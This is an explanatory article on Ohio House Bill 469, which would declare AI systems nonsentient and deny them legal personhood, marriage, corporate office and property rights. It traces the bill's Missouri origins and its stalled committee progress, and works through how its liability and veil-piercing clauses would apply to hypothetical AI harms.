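# Ohio House Bill 469: declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring legal personhood

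## What is House Bill 469, where did it come from, and how far has it got?

House Bill 469 is a proposed Ohio law that would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and deny them legal personhood, so that no AI system could marry, hold office in a company or own property. It would also make people and companies responsible for the harm that AI systems cause. Rep. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican from Licking County who chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, introduced the bill on 23 September 2025. His committee held three hearings that autumn and has recorded no vote since. As of 22 November 2026, the bill was still in committee in its original wording, and it will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends on 31 December 2026.

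The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is four pages long and would add twelve short sections to the Revised Code, the collected statutes of Ohio. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs by computation, which covers much more than chatbots. The Legislative Service Commission, the nonpartisan office that drafts and analyses bills for the legislature, published a summary four days before the first hearing. That summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), lists the denial of personhood, the ban on marriage and company leadership, a duty to put safety first in design, and a rule making users liable. Jokes about the bill have focused on the marriage ban, but Claggett has mostly talked about liability.

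### Personhood, sentience and consciousness

Legal personhood is the capacity in law to hold rights and duties. Both humans and companies have it. A bakery set up as a company can own its ovens, sign a lease, sue a supplier over spoiled flour and be sued by a customer who fell ill. Nobody thinks the bakery feels anything. The law treats it as a person because it is convenient for a single entity to hold the ovens and the debts even as the shareholders change.

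Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Consciousness is the broader capacity for subjective experience of any kind. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient.

Sentience doesn't determine legal personhood. A company such as a bakery is a legal person even though it isn't sentient. Nearly everyone accepts that a dog can suffer, yet the law treats it as property, and in Ohio its owner is generally liable if it bites someone. A legislature could therefore deny AI systems personhood without taking a view on what, if anything, they experience. House Bill 469 denies them personhood and also takes a view on their experience. One section declares AI systems nonsentient, denies them "any form of legal personhood" and adds that nobody may consider them to possess consciousness or self-awareness.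 The bill defines "person" to include companies and exclude AI systems, but it doesn't define sentience or consciousness.

### Claggett's reasons

Claggett's main concern is how courts will assign responsibility. He argues that Western law judges the responsibility of individuals, and that AI developers are building tools that imitate an individual's consciousness. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that he wants courts to say plainly that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." At the bill's first hearing, according to Signal Ohio, he said, "Humans are responsible, humans are liable before the court." He describes this as more a future problem than one Ohio's judges already face, and he wants the distinction written into law before AI becomes part of daily life.

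The marriage ban has a similar purpose. Claggett told Fox News that he wants to keep AI systems from acquiring the powers of a spouse, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone or holding power of attorney, the written authority to act for another person in legal and money matters. He does not expect many people to try to marry robots. Hospitals do turn to a husband or wife when a patient cannot speak, so a recognised marriage would matter there. But power of attorney comes from a signed document, and people often give it to someone they are not married to. A marriage ban alone would not stop an AI system from holding it, so the general bar on personhood would have to.

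His other reason is religious. He told Evans that humans bear the *imago dei*, the image of God in which Genesis says they were created, and that a synthetic intelligence does not, however well developed it becomes. He described the bill as an attempt to define "what is sentient and what will forever and always be non-sentient", and compared a talking machine to a talking donkey, which would still not be human.

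This last argument carries a different load from the others. A court can hold an owner liable for a sentient animal, so the liability argument would go through whatever turned out to be true of machine experience. Only the argument from the image of God supports the word "forever", because on that view no future capability and no discovery about machine minds could change the answer. It is also the reason least likely to persuade a legislator who does not share the theology, and such a legislator could back the liability clauses without it. (As law, "forever" lasts until a later General Assembly repeals it.)

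The marriage clause brought the bill some national attention. On *The Late Show* in October 2025, Stephen Colbert joked about Claggett: "No wonder he's against technology, his name is 200 years old." Claggett took the joke well and conceded to Evans that the clause was an "amusing" part of the bill. He then read aloud a social media post about a Japanese woman who had just married her AI boyfriend. "It's actually happened, okay?" he said. Such a ceremony has no legal effect in Japan, so the case is better evidence that some people want AI weddings than that marriage law has a gap.

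### The Missouri text

Seven months before Claggett introduced the Ohio bill, Rep. Phil Amato filed House Bill 1462, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, in Missouri. The two bills cover the same subjects in the same order, and mostly in the same sentences. BillTrack50, a service that tracks state legislation, dates the Missouri bill to 25 February 2025 and lists its last action as referral to the House Emerging Issues committee on 15 May.

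| Subject | Missouri subsection | Ohio section | Change in the Ohio wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 2 | 1357.01 | Spells out "AGI", "ASI" and "GAI" |
| Nonsentience, no personhood | 3 and 4 | 1357.02 | Adds that the declaration overrides other laws |
| Marriage | 5 | 1357.03 | Trivial |
| Company office | 6 | 1357.04 | None |
| Property | 7 | 1357.05 | "Person" replaces "human individuals or legally recognized organizations" |
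| Responsibility for harm | 8 | 1357.06 | Slight rephrasing |
| Owner's duty of oversight | 9 | 1357.07 | "Risk" for "risks" |
| No liability for the AI itself | 10 | 1357.08 | Voids attempts to hold an AI liable; Missouri's voids attempts to shift blame solely onto one |
| Safety mechanisms | 11 | 1357.09 | None |
| Labels such as "aligned" | 12 | 1357.10 | Slight rephrasing |
| Parent companies | 13 | 1357.11 | Starts from no liability and lists exceptions; Missouri's starts from the court's power to impose it |
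| Reporting of incidents | 14 | 1357.12 | Drops the word "severe" |

Ohio's version has no short title and omits Missouri's last subsection, which applied the act to AI systems in use on or after 28 August 2025. Most of the other changes look like a drafting office's edits to fit the borrowed language to Ohio's style. The section on parent companies is an exception because it reverses the Missouri rule.

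Both bills define "emergent properties" as behaviours of an AI system that its creators did not specifically program, and neither bill uses the term again. This shared oversight is more telling than the matching sentences. Two drafters working separately might both have thought to ban AI marriage, but they would hardly both have written the same definition and then forgotten to use it. The texts therefore have a common origin, though the match does not show who brought the wording to Columbus, or whether Claggett took it from Missouri's bill or from a third source that both bills drew on.

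Amato traced his version of the bill to a chance meeting with a retired professor at a lunch after a funeral, according to Leader Publications' *Arnold state legislator files bill to establish AI guardrails*, a local newspaper story about his refiling of the bill for the 2026 session. The professor, whom the story does not name, had taught AI and computer science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He had then started one AI company in California with a former student and another on his own, and both companies had since been sold. The professor volunteered to write rules for AI.

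The professor began by trying to define what AI could do. Amato told him that many legislators "did not grow up with computers" and asked for something simpler, so the professor turned to what AI could not do: get married, sit on a board, or be anyone's boss. "After going that approach, it basically wrote itself," Amato said. This is one man's recollection, and he was describing the later filing, though the title and passages the newspaper quotes are those of the 2025 bill. His account would explain why the text is a list of prohibitions followed by rules on liability. It also means that the most quoted clauses probably began as a teaching aid for lawmakers, with "AI can't get married" as a simple way to introduce the idea that some human must have switched the machine on.

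Missouri has since taken the idea further than Ohio. The Emerging Issues committee of the Missouri House of Representatives approved a reworked version, with new definitions of the parties involved, by 10 votes to 0 (summarised in *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*).

### Three hearings and no vote

A member introduces an Ohio bill in one chamber, which refers it to a committee. The committee hears witnesses, may amend the text, and votes on whether to "report" the bill (send it back to the full chamber for a vote). If the bill passes there, the other chamber repeats the process. Both chambers must agree on a single text before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. The Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, the official status page for House Bill 469, divides this process into nine steps. On 22 November 2026 it marked two as complete: introduction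 in the House and arrival in a House committee.

The Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Status* records the bill's introduction on 23 September 2025 and its referral to the Technology and Innovation committee on 1 October. Claggett was the bill's only sponsor and, as chairman of that committee, would preside over it.

He was also the only witness at the first hearing, on 21 October. Two supporters testified at the second, on 4 November. Brendan Steinhauser spoke for The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group he heads, and John Crisp, an information security officer, spoke for Falcon Forge AI, the Toledo company he founded. According to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025), Crisp argued that every algorithm has a human author, deployer and beneficiary, and that they must answer for it. He also asked for state technical standards, which the bill does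 not include, including audit trails showing which human made each decision and when.

The only registered opponent, David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, testified at the third hearing, on 13 November. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists the other two witnesses that day as "interested parties", the label for people who testify without formally taking a side. They were Stephanie Stock of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom, a group known for opposing vaccine mandates, and Cory Scott of the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University. Including Claggett, three witnesses spoke for the bill, one spoke against it, and two took no formal side. That is little testimony for a bill that would affect marriage, company law, property and liability.

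TechNet and Scott disagreed on many things, but both told the committee that the definition of AI was too broad. Scott pointed out that it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Claggett accepted the point and told Evans that amendments were coming. He said he would work on the definition in particular, "to tighten up that language on what we mean, what we don't mean."

A year later, no new language had appeared. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*, the committee's own record of the bill, listed the same three hearings and no amendments on 9 November 2026, and the status page still listed the current version as "As Introduced" on 22 November. Claggett may have drafted new language, but the committee has not adopted any, so the bill before the House is still the version he said needed tightening.

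### Why Ohio's AI bills stalled

The committee gave House Bill 469 no fourth hearing, even though its chairman, Claggett, was the bill's sponsor. In an interview for State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025), published twelve days after the third hearing, he said that the committee had about 15 AI-related measures before it and predicted that many would get out of committee. Dalmar TV's *Ohio Lawmakers Weigh AI Regulations as Trump Executive Order Limits State Authority* listed the personhood bill among those the committee expected to review in the new year. Several other AI bills had also stalled by February 2026, when the legislature had dozens of them, according to the Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026).

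Federal efforts to block state AI laws are part of the explanation. In 2025 the US Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in November House Republicans discussed adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Claggett was one of 280 state lawmakers, from both parties, who signed a letter to Congress against it. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups.

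The executive order cannot repeal state statutes, but it threatens to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI rules the administration finds too "onerous". It also calls for a national framework that would forbid conflicting state laws. WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, reported in May 2026 that the Department of Justice had joined the legal fight against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

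Before the order was signed, Claggett told State Affairs that he agreed with the president about having one national system "in the macro-philosophical sense", but that he was "not going to stand here and allow Ohioans to be damaged" by criminals using AI. WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025) reports that Sen. Louis Blessing III, a Republican, and Rep. Christine Cockley, a Democrat, filed matching resolutions against the order. A spokesman for the Senate's Republican majority said that Blessing spoke for himself, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, like the president, wanted a light national standard.

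House Speaker Matt Huffman was the most important doubter, because a bill that leaves committee still needs a place on the House calendar. When the White House published its proposed framework in the spring of 2026, Huffman pointed to the US Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. In State Affairs' *White House AI framework draws lawmakers' attention* (2026), he called AI "the kind of thing that is appropriate for the federal government to consider", but left law enforcement and the protection of minors to the states. Claggett had by then grown more cautious too. He wanted his committee to spend time on the framework, and said that how fast Congress acted "has a bearing on how we act."

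In May, WCPO asked Huffman why the AI bills had not advanced. He said that the technology was hard for members to understand and that one state's regulation of AI would have effects beyond its borders. "I don't have a specific answer on AI," he added. The bills in that report dealt with deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Those bills had little public opposition and still had not advanced, so a bill about personhood had poor prospects.

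Still, Huffman's constitutional worry applies to some parts of House Bill 469 more than others. States have long decided who may marry, who may direct a company and who counts as a person in their courts, and an Ohio rule on these subjects interferes little with trade elsewhere. The liability clauses are more vulnerable to his objection because they would apply to a California developer whose product did harm in Ohio. Nobody in the leadership seems to have drawn this distinction in public, and the personhood bill was delayed along with the others.

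By autumn, the session was nearly over. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers of both parties were still trying to meet the December deadline, with little chance of success. Three days later, Ford (2026), citing the Ohio Capital Journal, reported in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that eight AI-related bills were in Claggett's committee. House Bill 469 was in the same committee and faced the same deadline, whether or not it was one of the eight.

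Other subjects were dominating the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new legislature. Buchanan (2026), in *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end*, named abortion, gun rights and data centers among them. To become law by 31 December, House Bill 469 would still need a committee vote, passage by the full House, the whole Senate process and delivery to the governor. Ohio does not carry unfinished bills over from one General Assembly to the next, so if the bill is unfinished by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027 under a new number.

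## What would the bill stop an AI system from being or owning?

An AI system cannot marry, sit on a corporate board or own a house in Ohio today. The first five sections of House Bill 469 would put those limits in writing. The bill would also create a new rule about who gets the assets that an AI system handles, which is hard to apply when several parties share responsibility for the system. Because of that rule, FindLaw, a legal information site, was wrong to conclude that none of the bill's provisions would appear to modify existing law, though its conclusion is nearly right for marriage and boards of directors.

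### What counts as AI

Section 1357.01 defines AI as any software, machine or system that meets two conditions. It must be capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving", and it must produce outputs by data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic "or other computational methods". Every computer program meets the second condition, since running a program is a computational method. Only the first condition can therefore exclude a program, and the bill doesn't define "simulating" or "humanlike".

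The bill's definition of AI is so broad that, on a plain reading, it covers both of Cory Scott's examples, spellcheckers and GPS navigation. A spellchecker compares each typed word with a dictionary and guesses what the writer meant, as a proofreader does. GPS navigation searches a road network for the quickest route, a problem that people also solve in their heads. TechNet warned, as Evans reported, that the bill could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software". *Married to the Wrong Idea*, a critique from the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that favours light regulation, lists trading bots, loan-approval algorithms and smart contracts as further examples. Smart contracts are programs that carry out a transaction automatically once preset conditions are met.

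This breadth is harmless in some parts of the bill, such as the ban on marriage, because nobody loses anything if the ban also covers a spellchecker. It matters in clauses that have financial consequences or impose duties on people.

In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, Alexander and Simon (2025), a human rights lawyer and a philosophy professor, discuss brain implants that might restore memory in people with Alzheimer's disease and prosthetic limbs that use machine learning to interpret nerve signals. They ask whether a veteran with such a limb could still marry under the bill, though they accept that the drafters surely didn't intend to prevent it. The bill's text supports the veteran's right to marry. The limb might be an AI system, but its wearer is still a natural person, and the bill's definition of "person" includes natural persons. A judge would have to treat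 the veteran and the limb as a single "system" to bar the marriage.

The bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as Strohacker also noticed. The unused definition does no harm of this kind, because a definition has no effect unless a clause uses it.

### The declaration of nonsentience

Division (A) of section 1357.02 declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state", regardless of any other law. Division (B) bars them from legal personhood and denies that they are conscious.

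Ohio law already leans against treating AI systems as persons, and the bill would make that rule stricter. Section 1.59 of the Ohio Revised Code defines "person" for any statute without its own definition. The definition "includes" individuals, corporations, business trusts, estates, trusts, partnerships and associations, and it does not require sentience. A lawyer could argue that the word "includes" lets a court add to the list, but the bill's Division (B) would rule out that argument for AI systems.

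Division (A) would mainly affect legal protections that don't require personhood, since declaring AI systems nonsentient closes off no route to personhood. Ohio punishes cruelty to dogs, for example, largely because dogs can suffer. Even with a ban on AI personhood, someone could argue by analogy that the law should restrain cruel treatment of an AI system. Division (A) would block that argument, because judges would have to treat the system as nonsentient whatever expert witnesses said, and state agencies could not write rules that assumed it was sentient.

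That argument would probably fail today because cruelty laws protect animals and software isn't an animal, so the declaration mostly guards against future claims. The rest of the chapter would work without it. Alexander and Simon give the example that the law stops people from marrying animals without denying that animals have feelings.

The declaration would cover only Ohio law, so it would not bind a federal judge applying a federal statute or an Indiana court applying Indiana law. A later General Assembly could repeal it or write an exception. The words "notwithstanding any other law" would at most require future drafters to make any exception explicit. If a law passed in 2035 protected certain AI systems from suffering but left section 1357.02 in place, a court would have to decide how the two apply together.

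The state's budget analysts found that the bill would have no direct fiscal effect on state or local government (Meeker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*). That fits a declaration that changes no existing programme, though a fiscal note measures only public spending and doesn't cover private rights.

### Marriage

Under section 1357.03, no AI system could be the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system, or hold any similar status. Any attempt at such a union would be void. Courts would treat it as never having existed, so the human partner would not need a divorce.

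Existing Ohio law already prevents an AI system from marrying. *Chapter 3101* of the Ohio Revised Code allows only "persons" to marry, and generally only from the age of 18. Applicants must appear in person at a probate court, state on oath their name, age, birthplace and parents' names, and show proof of age such as a birth certificate or passport. A sick or disabled applicant can stay at home, but must provide an affidavit from a medical professional and another of their own. A chatbot could meet nearly none of these requirements. Anyone who performed the wedding without a licence would already risk a $500 fine and up to six months in jail, and House Bill 469 adds no further penalty.

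The bill would change the law slightly. Chapter 3101 bars the state from extending the specific benefits of marriage to unmarried couples, but that rule covers relationships between "persons", so it doesn't apply to a human and a chatbot. The bill's reference to domestic partners would cover them. The bill would also give Ohio courts a clear reason to refuse to recognize AI marriages if another state or country ever allowed them.

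The spousal powers at stake are mainly the medical and financial decisions that concerned Claggett, and Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI defended the marriage clause for the same reason. A surviving spouse also normally inherits when there is no will, but the bill's property clause would separately block an AI spouse from inheriting. FindLaw lists power of attorney among the bill's prohibitions, but the bill never mentions it.

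Alexander and Simon, who agree that people should not be able to marry chatbots, cite a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Of about 1,000 American high school students, 19% said that they or someone they knew had had a "romantic relationship" with an AI. Because the question includes acquaintances, many students could have been describing the same relationship, and the answers don't show that anyone wanted to marry an AI. Alexander and Simon would prefer a narrower ban on contracts or ceremonies that claim to create a legal marriage with a text-based "auto-regressive" language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. That would avoid the problem of the veteran's limb, but it would tie marriage law to one engineering method. A companion built another way would still have no birth certificate, but the ban would not cover it.

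### Company office

Section 1357.04 would bar an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, or from holding a "similar role" in one. Any such appointment would be void.

The Ohio Revised Code already requires the directors of a business corporation to be natural persons aged at least 18 (*Section 1701.56*), and nonprofit directors must also be natural persons (*Section 1702.27*). The law is less explicit about officers. *Section 1701.64* (2016) has the directors elect a president, a secretary and a treasurer, and refers to the holder of an office as a "person". In corporation law that word covers companies as well as humans, and *Chapter 1701* introduces its list of persons with "without limitation", which leaves the list open to additions. The bill would remove any doubt about whether software could count as a person.

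Limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners are called members, have looser rules. *Section 1706.01* of the Ohio Revised Code defines a manager as a "person" whom the company or its members have designated and who has agreed to serve, and its list of persons doesn't include software. But a business can let software run its affairs without giving it a title. The law firm FBT Gibbons (2026) explains that under the LLC act in force since 2022, a person's authority to act for the company no longer depends on their title.

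Suppose two sisters own a vending-machine business as an LLC. If an AI system recommends which snacks to stock and a sister places the order, the system is only an adviser. If it orders up to $2,000 of stock a week within limits the sisters have set, it acts for them, but they still manage the company. Now suppose the sisters sign an agreement committing the company to every contract the system chooses, and afterwards only collect the profits. They have not appointed the system as manager, but the bill would also forbid it to "serve as" one, and a court could well find that it does. *Section 1706.30* of the Ohio Revised Code would support that finding because it places an LLC's affairs under the direction and oversight of its members.

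The bill does not specify how much a human must review, so a sister who signed whatever the system produced might technically comply. It also does not settle what happens to the company's contracts. It voids the appointment of an AI manager but not the orders the system has placed, so a supplier who delivered 10,000 chocolate bars could still argue that the sisters had authorised the purchase.

"Manager" also has an everyday sense, and software that assigns shifts to delivery drivers does part of a manager's job. The professor behind the Missouri text reportedly wanted to say that AI could not be anyone's boss. Next to "officer" and "director", though, the word more naturally means someone who runs the company, and on that reading the ban wouldn't cover scheduling software. The clause covers leadership roles, and a chatbot that answers customers' questions doesn't hold one. The Consumer Choice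 Center therefore goes too far when it warns that a ban on AI systems serving "in any capacity" could stop them from speaking for organisations.

Companies formed outside Ohio are a harder case. Since 2021 Wyoming has recognised a type of LLC that smart contracts can help to manage. *Section 1706.061* of the Ohio Revised Code (2021) applies Ohio law to the internal affairs of Ohio LLCs, but *Section 1706.51* applies the home state's law to those of an outside LLC, including its agents' authority. Ohio cannot refuse to register an outside LLC solely because the two states' laws differ, but it can bar the company from any activity closed to Ohio LLCs.

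House Bill 469 would apply to "any" legal entity, with no exception for those formed in other states. A court would have to decide whether having an AI manager is an activity or an internal affair. Internal affair is the more natural reading, because who runs a company is a basic part of its internal organisation. The company clause also lacks the phrase "notwithstanding any other law", which the declaration of nonsentience includes. That is another reason to think section 1706.51 would still apply. If so, a business that wanted an AI manager could form in a state that allowed one and then register in Ohio.

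### Property

Section 1357.05 would bar AI systems from being recognized as legal entities that can own, control or hold title to property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. This would change little, since only persons can own property now. Division (B) would add a new rule by attributing all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system to "the person responsible" for its development, deployment or operation.

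A cryptocurrency wallet shows the difficulty, because whoever has its secret key can move the coins. A dentist in Dayton might put $10,000 into a wallet, give the key to an AI trading agent, and find $14,000 there a year later. If the dentist wrote the agent and runs it on a laptop at home, the money is clearly the dentist's under the rule, because the dentist developed, deployed and operates the agent.

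Most people would buy the service instead. If a California company developed the agent, a Columbus firm offers it through an app, and the dentist switches it on and sets its limits, each of the three could arguably be "the person responsible". The bill doesn't rank them, and its definition of "owner" includes all three because it covers anyone who creates, deploys or operates an AI system.

Under ordinary property law and the app's terms of service, the $14,000 would presumably belong to the dentist, less any fees. A sensible court would probably keep that result by reading the clause to mean only that the agent itself owns nothing. But the word "managed" covers the dentist's original $10,000 as well as the profit. If the Columbus firm went bankrupt, its creditors could argue that Ohio law attributes every customer's wallet to the firm because it deployed the agent. Bankruptcy courts generally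 look to state law to decide what a debtor owns, so the argument would be worth making. The creditors ought to lose, but the dentist might have to pay a lawyer to contest the claim. The legislature could avoid this by attributing the assets to whoever would own them under other law.

The Consumer Choice Center fears a more drastic result, in which Ohio would treat smart contracts that control digital assets as void, but the bill's text doesn't support this. Unlike the marriage and company clauses, the property clause doesn't declare any acts void. It denies AI systems legal recognition as controllers of property, which is different from forbidding software to move money.

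The group has a better point about programs that no single person owns once they are running. Thousands of strangers may deposit coins in a smart contract whose author no longer works on it. Nobody deploys or operates it in the usual sense, so the search for "the person responsible" could end with the author, who would be credited with owning other people's coins. The brain implants that worried Alexander and Simon raise a similar problem. If an implant's recordings are valuable, the clause could attribute them to the manufacturer as easily as to the patient.

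The clause would have less effect on intellectual property, because federal law governs patents and copyright and overrides conflicting state law. Federal appeals courts have twice ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who tried to register one AI system as an inventor and another as an author. The courts held that an inventor must be a natural person (*Thaler v. Vidal*, 2022) and that copyright requires a human author (*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). A picture with no human author therefore has no copyright for Ohio to attribute to anyone. When there is a human author, federal law gives the copyright first to that person, or to their employer for work done on the job, and Ohio could not give it to the developer of the image software instead. State law has more influence over trade secrets and over contracts that transfer an existing patent or copyright.

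## Who would pay when an AI system causes harm?

Under House Bill 469, the person or business that put an AI system to use would usually be liable for the harm it caused. The developer would also be liable if a defect caused the harm, but a parent company would be liable only in a few cases. Much of this resembles what a court might do today. But the bill's definition of "owner" includes whoever created the system, so a developer might have to pay even when its product had no defect.

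### How the clauses would apply to one injury

Suppose a walk-in clinic in Akron buys a triage agent, an AI system that sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Patients type their symptoms into a tablet in the waiting room. A 38-year-old man reports a tight chest and an aching jaw. The agent ranks him as non-urgent, he waits three hours, and a heart attack permanently damages his heart.

Under Section 1357.06(A), "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" is responsible for any "direct or indirect harm" the system causes, even if someone misused it. The clinic deploys and operates the agent, so it is an owner.

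The meaning of "responsibility" is less clear. It could mean strict liability, so the clinic would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Or it could mean only that any fault lies with humans rather than the machine, so the patient would still have to prove that someone was careless.

Section 1357.07 supports the milder reading. It requires owners to keep proper oversight of any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and says that failing to do so "may constitute negligence". If owners were strictly liable, the legislature would have little reason to specify when they might be negligent. Under the milder reading, the patient's case would depend on whether the clinic should have let a man with chest pain wait based only on the agent's assessment. A nurse who checked the non-urgent list every fifteen minutes would probably have caught the mistake.

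The bill doesn't define "user". The patient typed in his own symptoms, so the clinic's lawyer could argue that he was the user who "employed" the agent and must bear his own loss. A court would surely reject that argument, since the clinic, not the patient, chose the agent. The argument is harder to dismiss when someone consults a chatbot at home. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. Under Ohio's bill, OpenAI would be an owner and the pastor a user, with no rule for deciding which of them bears the loss.

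Under Section 1357.06(B), the patient in Akron could also sue the developer if a defect in the agent's design, construction or instructions caused the injury. Training the agent mostly on older patients' records, so that it missed heart attacks in younger people, could be a design defect. A manual that didn't tell clinics to have a nurse review chest pain could be a defect in the instructions.

The developer would not be liable for the clinic's misuse of the system without proof of "negligence or design defects". That exception leaves out defective instructions, which is odd because poor instructions often cause misuse.

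Section 1357.08 would void any attempt to hold the agent itself liable. This would change little, because the patient can't sue the agent today either. The section would stop a jury from assigning the agent a share of the blame, but the clinic could still argue that nobody had been careless.

Section 1357.09 requires developers, manufacturers and owners to "prioritize safety mechanisms". It also provides that regular risk assessments "may be required", but does not specify who could require them. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University thought this duty too abstract. According to Evans, Scott would prefer to make companies disclose how they modelled risk during development.

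Under section 1357.10, labels such as "aligned" (roughly, pursuing the goals its makers intended), "ethically trained" or "value locked" do not by themselves reduce anyone's liability. A developer's brochure that uses such labels would therefore be no defence, but test results showing that the agent caught nearly every heart attack might be. The section also leaves owners responsible for "demonstrating" adequate safety features, which arguably puts the burden of proof on the clinic.

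Section 1357.12 requires owners or developers to "promptly notify the relevant authorities" of incidents involving significant bodily harm, death or major property damage. The clinic's manager would have to guess whether that meant the health department, the medical board or the police. The bill sets no deadline and no penalty. By contrast, House Bill 524, a bill on harmful AI content in the same committee, would let the Attorney General investigate violations and impose civil penalties of up to $50,000 each, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

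### Is the developer an owner too?

Ohio House Bill 469 defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. The developer created the triage agent. What follows can be read in two ways.

If courts read "owner" broadly, the developer is an owner and shares responsibility under section 1357.06(A). The developer might then have to pay even if the agent had no defect and the clinic had ignored the manual, because an owner's responsibility extends to misuse. The phrase "who directed or employed the AI" might not protect the developer, because courts often apply such a phrase only to the nearest noun, here "user".

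On a narrow reading, the phrase applies to owners as well as users. An owner would be responsible under (A) only if they put the agent to work on this patient, and the developer would be liable only for defects or negligence under (B). This reading fits the section as a whole better, because (B) protects developers from liability for other people's misuse, and that protection would have no effect if (A) made them liable anyway.

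Claggett clearly intends the narrow reading. He told Evans that if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software." The Legislative Service Commission's analysis is less helpful because Strohacker assigns responsibility for harm to "the user or owner of the system" and leaves out the phrase about directing or employing it.

The narrow reading works well for a program that the clinic installs on its own computers, but many AI products run on the developer's servers. If the tablets send each patient's symptoms to the developer, and the developer updates the agent every month and can switch it off, then the developer also operates and controls the agent it created. Deleting "creates" from the definition would not settle that case. The legislature would have to decide whether a company that runs one agent for a thousand clinics should be liable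 for every mistake the agent makes, or only for defects and the company's own negligence.

Meeker reported that the state's budget analysts thought the bill might clarify liability and make AI cases easier for courts to decide. It might eventually, but the first case like this one would probably need an appeal to establish who counts as an owner.

### Reaching the parent company

Now suppose the developer is a subsidiary with $40,000 in the bank and no insurance, and its parent company is worth $2 billion. If the patient won $3 million from the developer alone, he would collect almost none of it. His lawyer would ask the court to pierce the corporate veil, which means holding the parent liable for what its subsidiary owes.

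Ohio courts rarely hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's actions. Under the Ohio Supreme Court's decision in *Minno v. Pro-Fab, Inc.* (2009), a plaintiff must prove that the parent controlled the subsidiary so completely that the subsidiary had no separate existence, that the parent used that control to commit fraud, an illegal act or a similarly unlawful act against the plaintiff, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result.

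Ordinary wrongdoing by a subsidiary isn't enough to make its parent company liable. In the Ohio Supreme Court's *Dombroski v. WellPoint, Inc* (2008), a deaf woman sued her insurer's parent company after the insurer refused to pay for a second cochlear implant. The court assumed that the parent had complete control of the insurer but dismissed the claim against the parent because an insurer's bad faith is a "straightforward tort". A claim against a parent company over a subsidiary's badly designed triage agent would probably fail for the same reason.

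The Missouri bill that shares Ohio's wording took a more generous approach to victims. Under the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1462*, courts could pierce the veil when an AI system caused significant harm and any one of three things was true:

- someone had deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages;
- someone had used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability;
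- a parent company or key stakeholder had directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield.

The patient would not need to prove complete control or fraud.

Ohio's section 1357.11 lists nearly the same three cases as Missouri's text. Parent companies, controlling entities and "key stakeholders" are not liable through veil piercing for violations of the chapter unless the plaintiff proves one of those cases. Missouri's wording allows courts to pierce the veil in such cases, but Ohio's leaves open whether proving one is enough.

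If the list replaces the existing test, the patient could win by proving that the parent deliberately underfunded the developer. If the list adds to that test, he would have a harder case than he does now. The parent of an AI company would then have more protection than the parent of a ladder manufacturer, which would be strange for a bill meant to stop companies from blaming their machines to avoid liability.

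Division (B) of the section favours the patient. It forbids using corporate liability protections to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI, "particularly in cases of reckless, negligent, or deceptive conduct". But if ordinary negligence removed those protections, the list in division (A) would be pointless, so a court would have to find a way to reconcile the two divisions.

The patient may find it easier to sue the parent company directly for its own failure of oversight, if its managers decided to release the agent despite poor test results. A parent that controls an AI system is itself an owner under the bill, and section 1357.11 limits only claims that rely on piercing the corporate veil.

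The same route could reach a sister company (one with the same shareholders). In *Minno*, an injured ironworker could not reach a sister company's insurance by piercing the corporate veil, because neither company owned the other. A sister company that ran the triage agent's servers would itself be an owner.

### Does existing law already cover AI?

Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI argued that the bill would close a "dangerous loophole", in which a company deploys an AI system and then denies responsibility for what its "AI agent" did. Air Canada tried this in 2024, when it argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the misleading advice it gave about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay, without needing a statute like the one proposed in Ohio.

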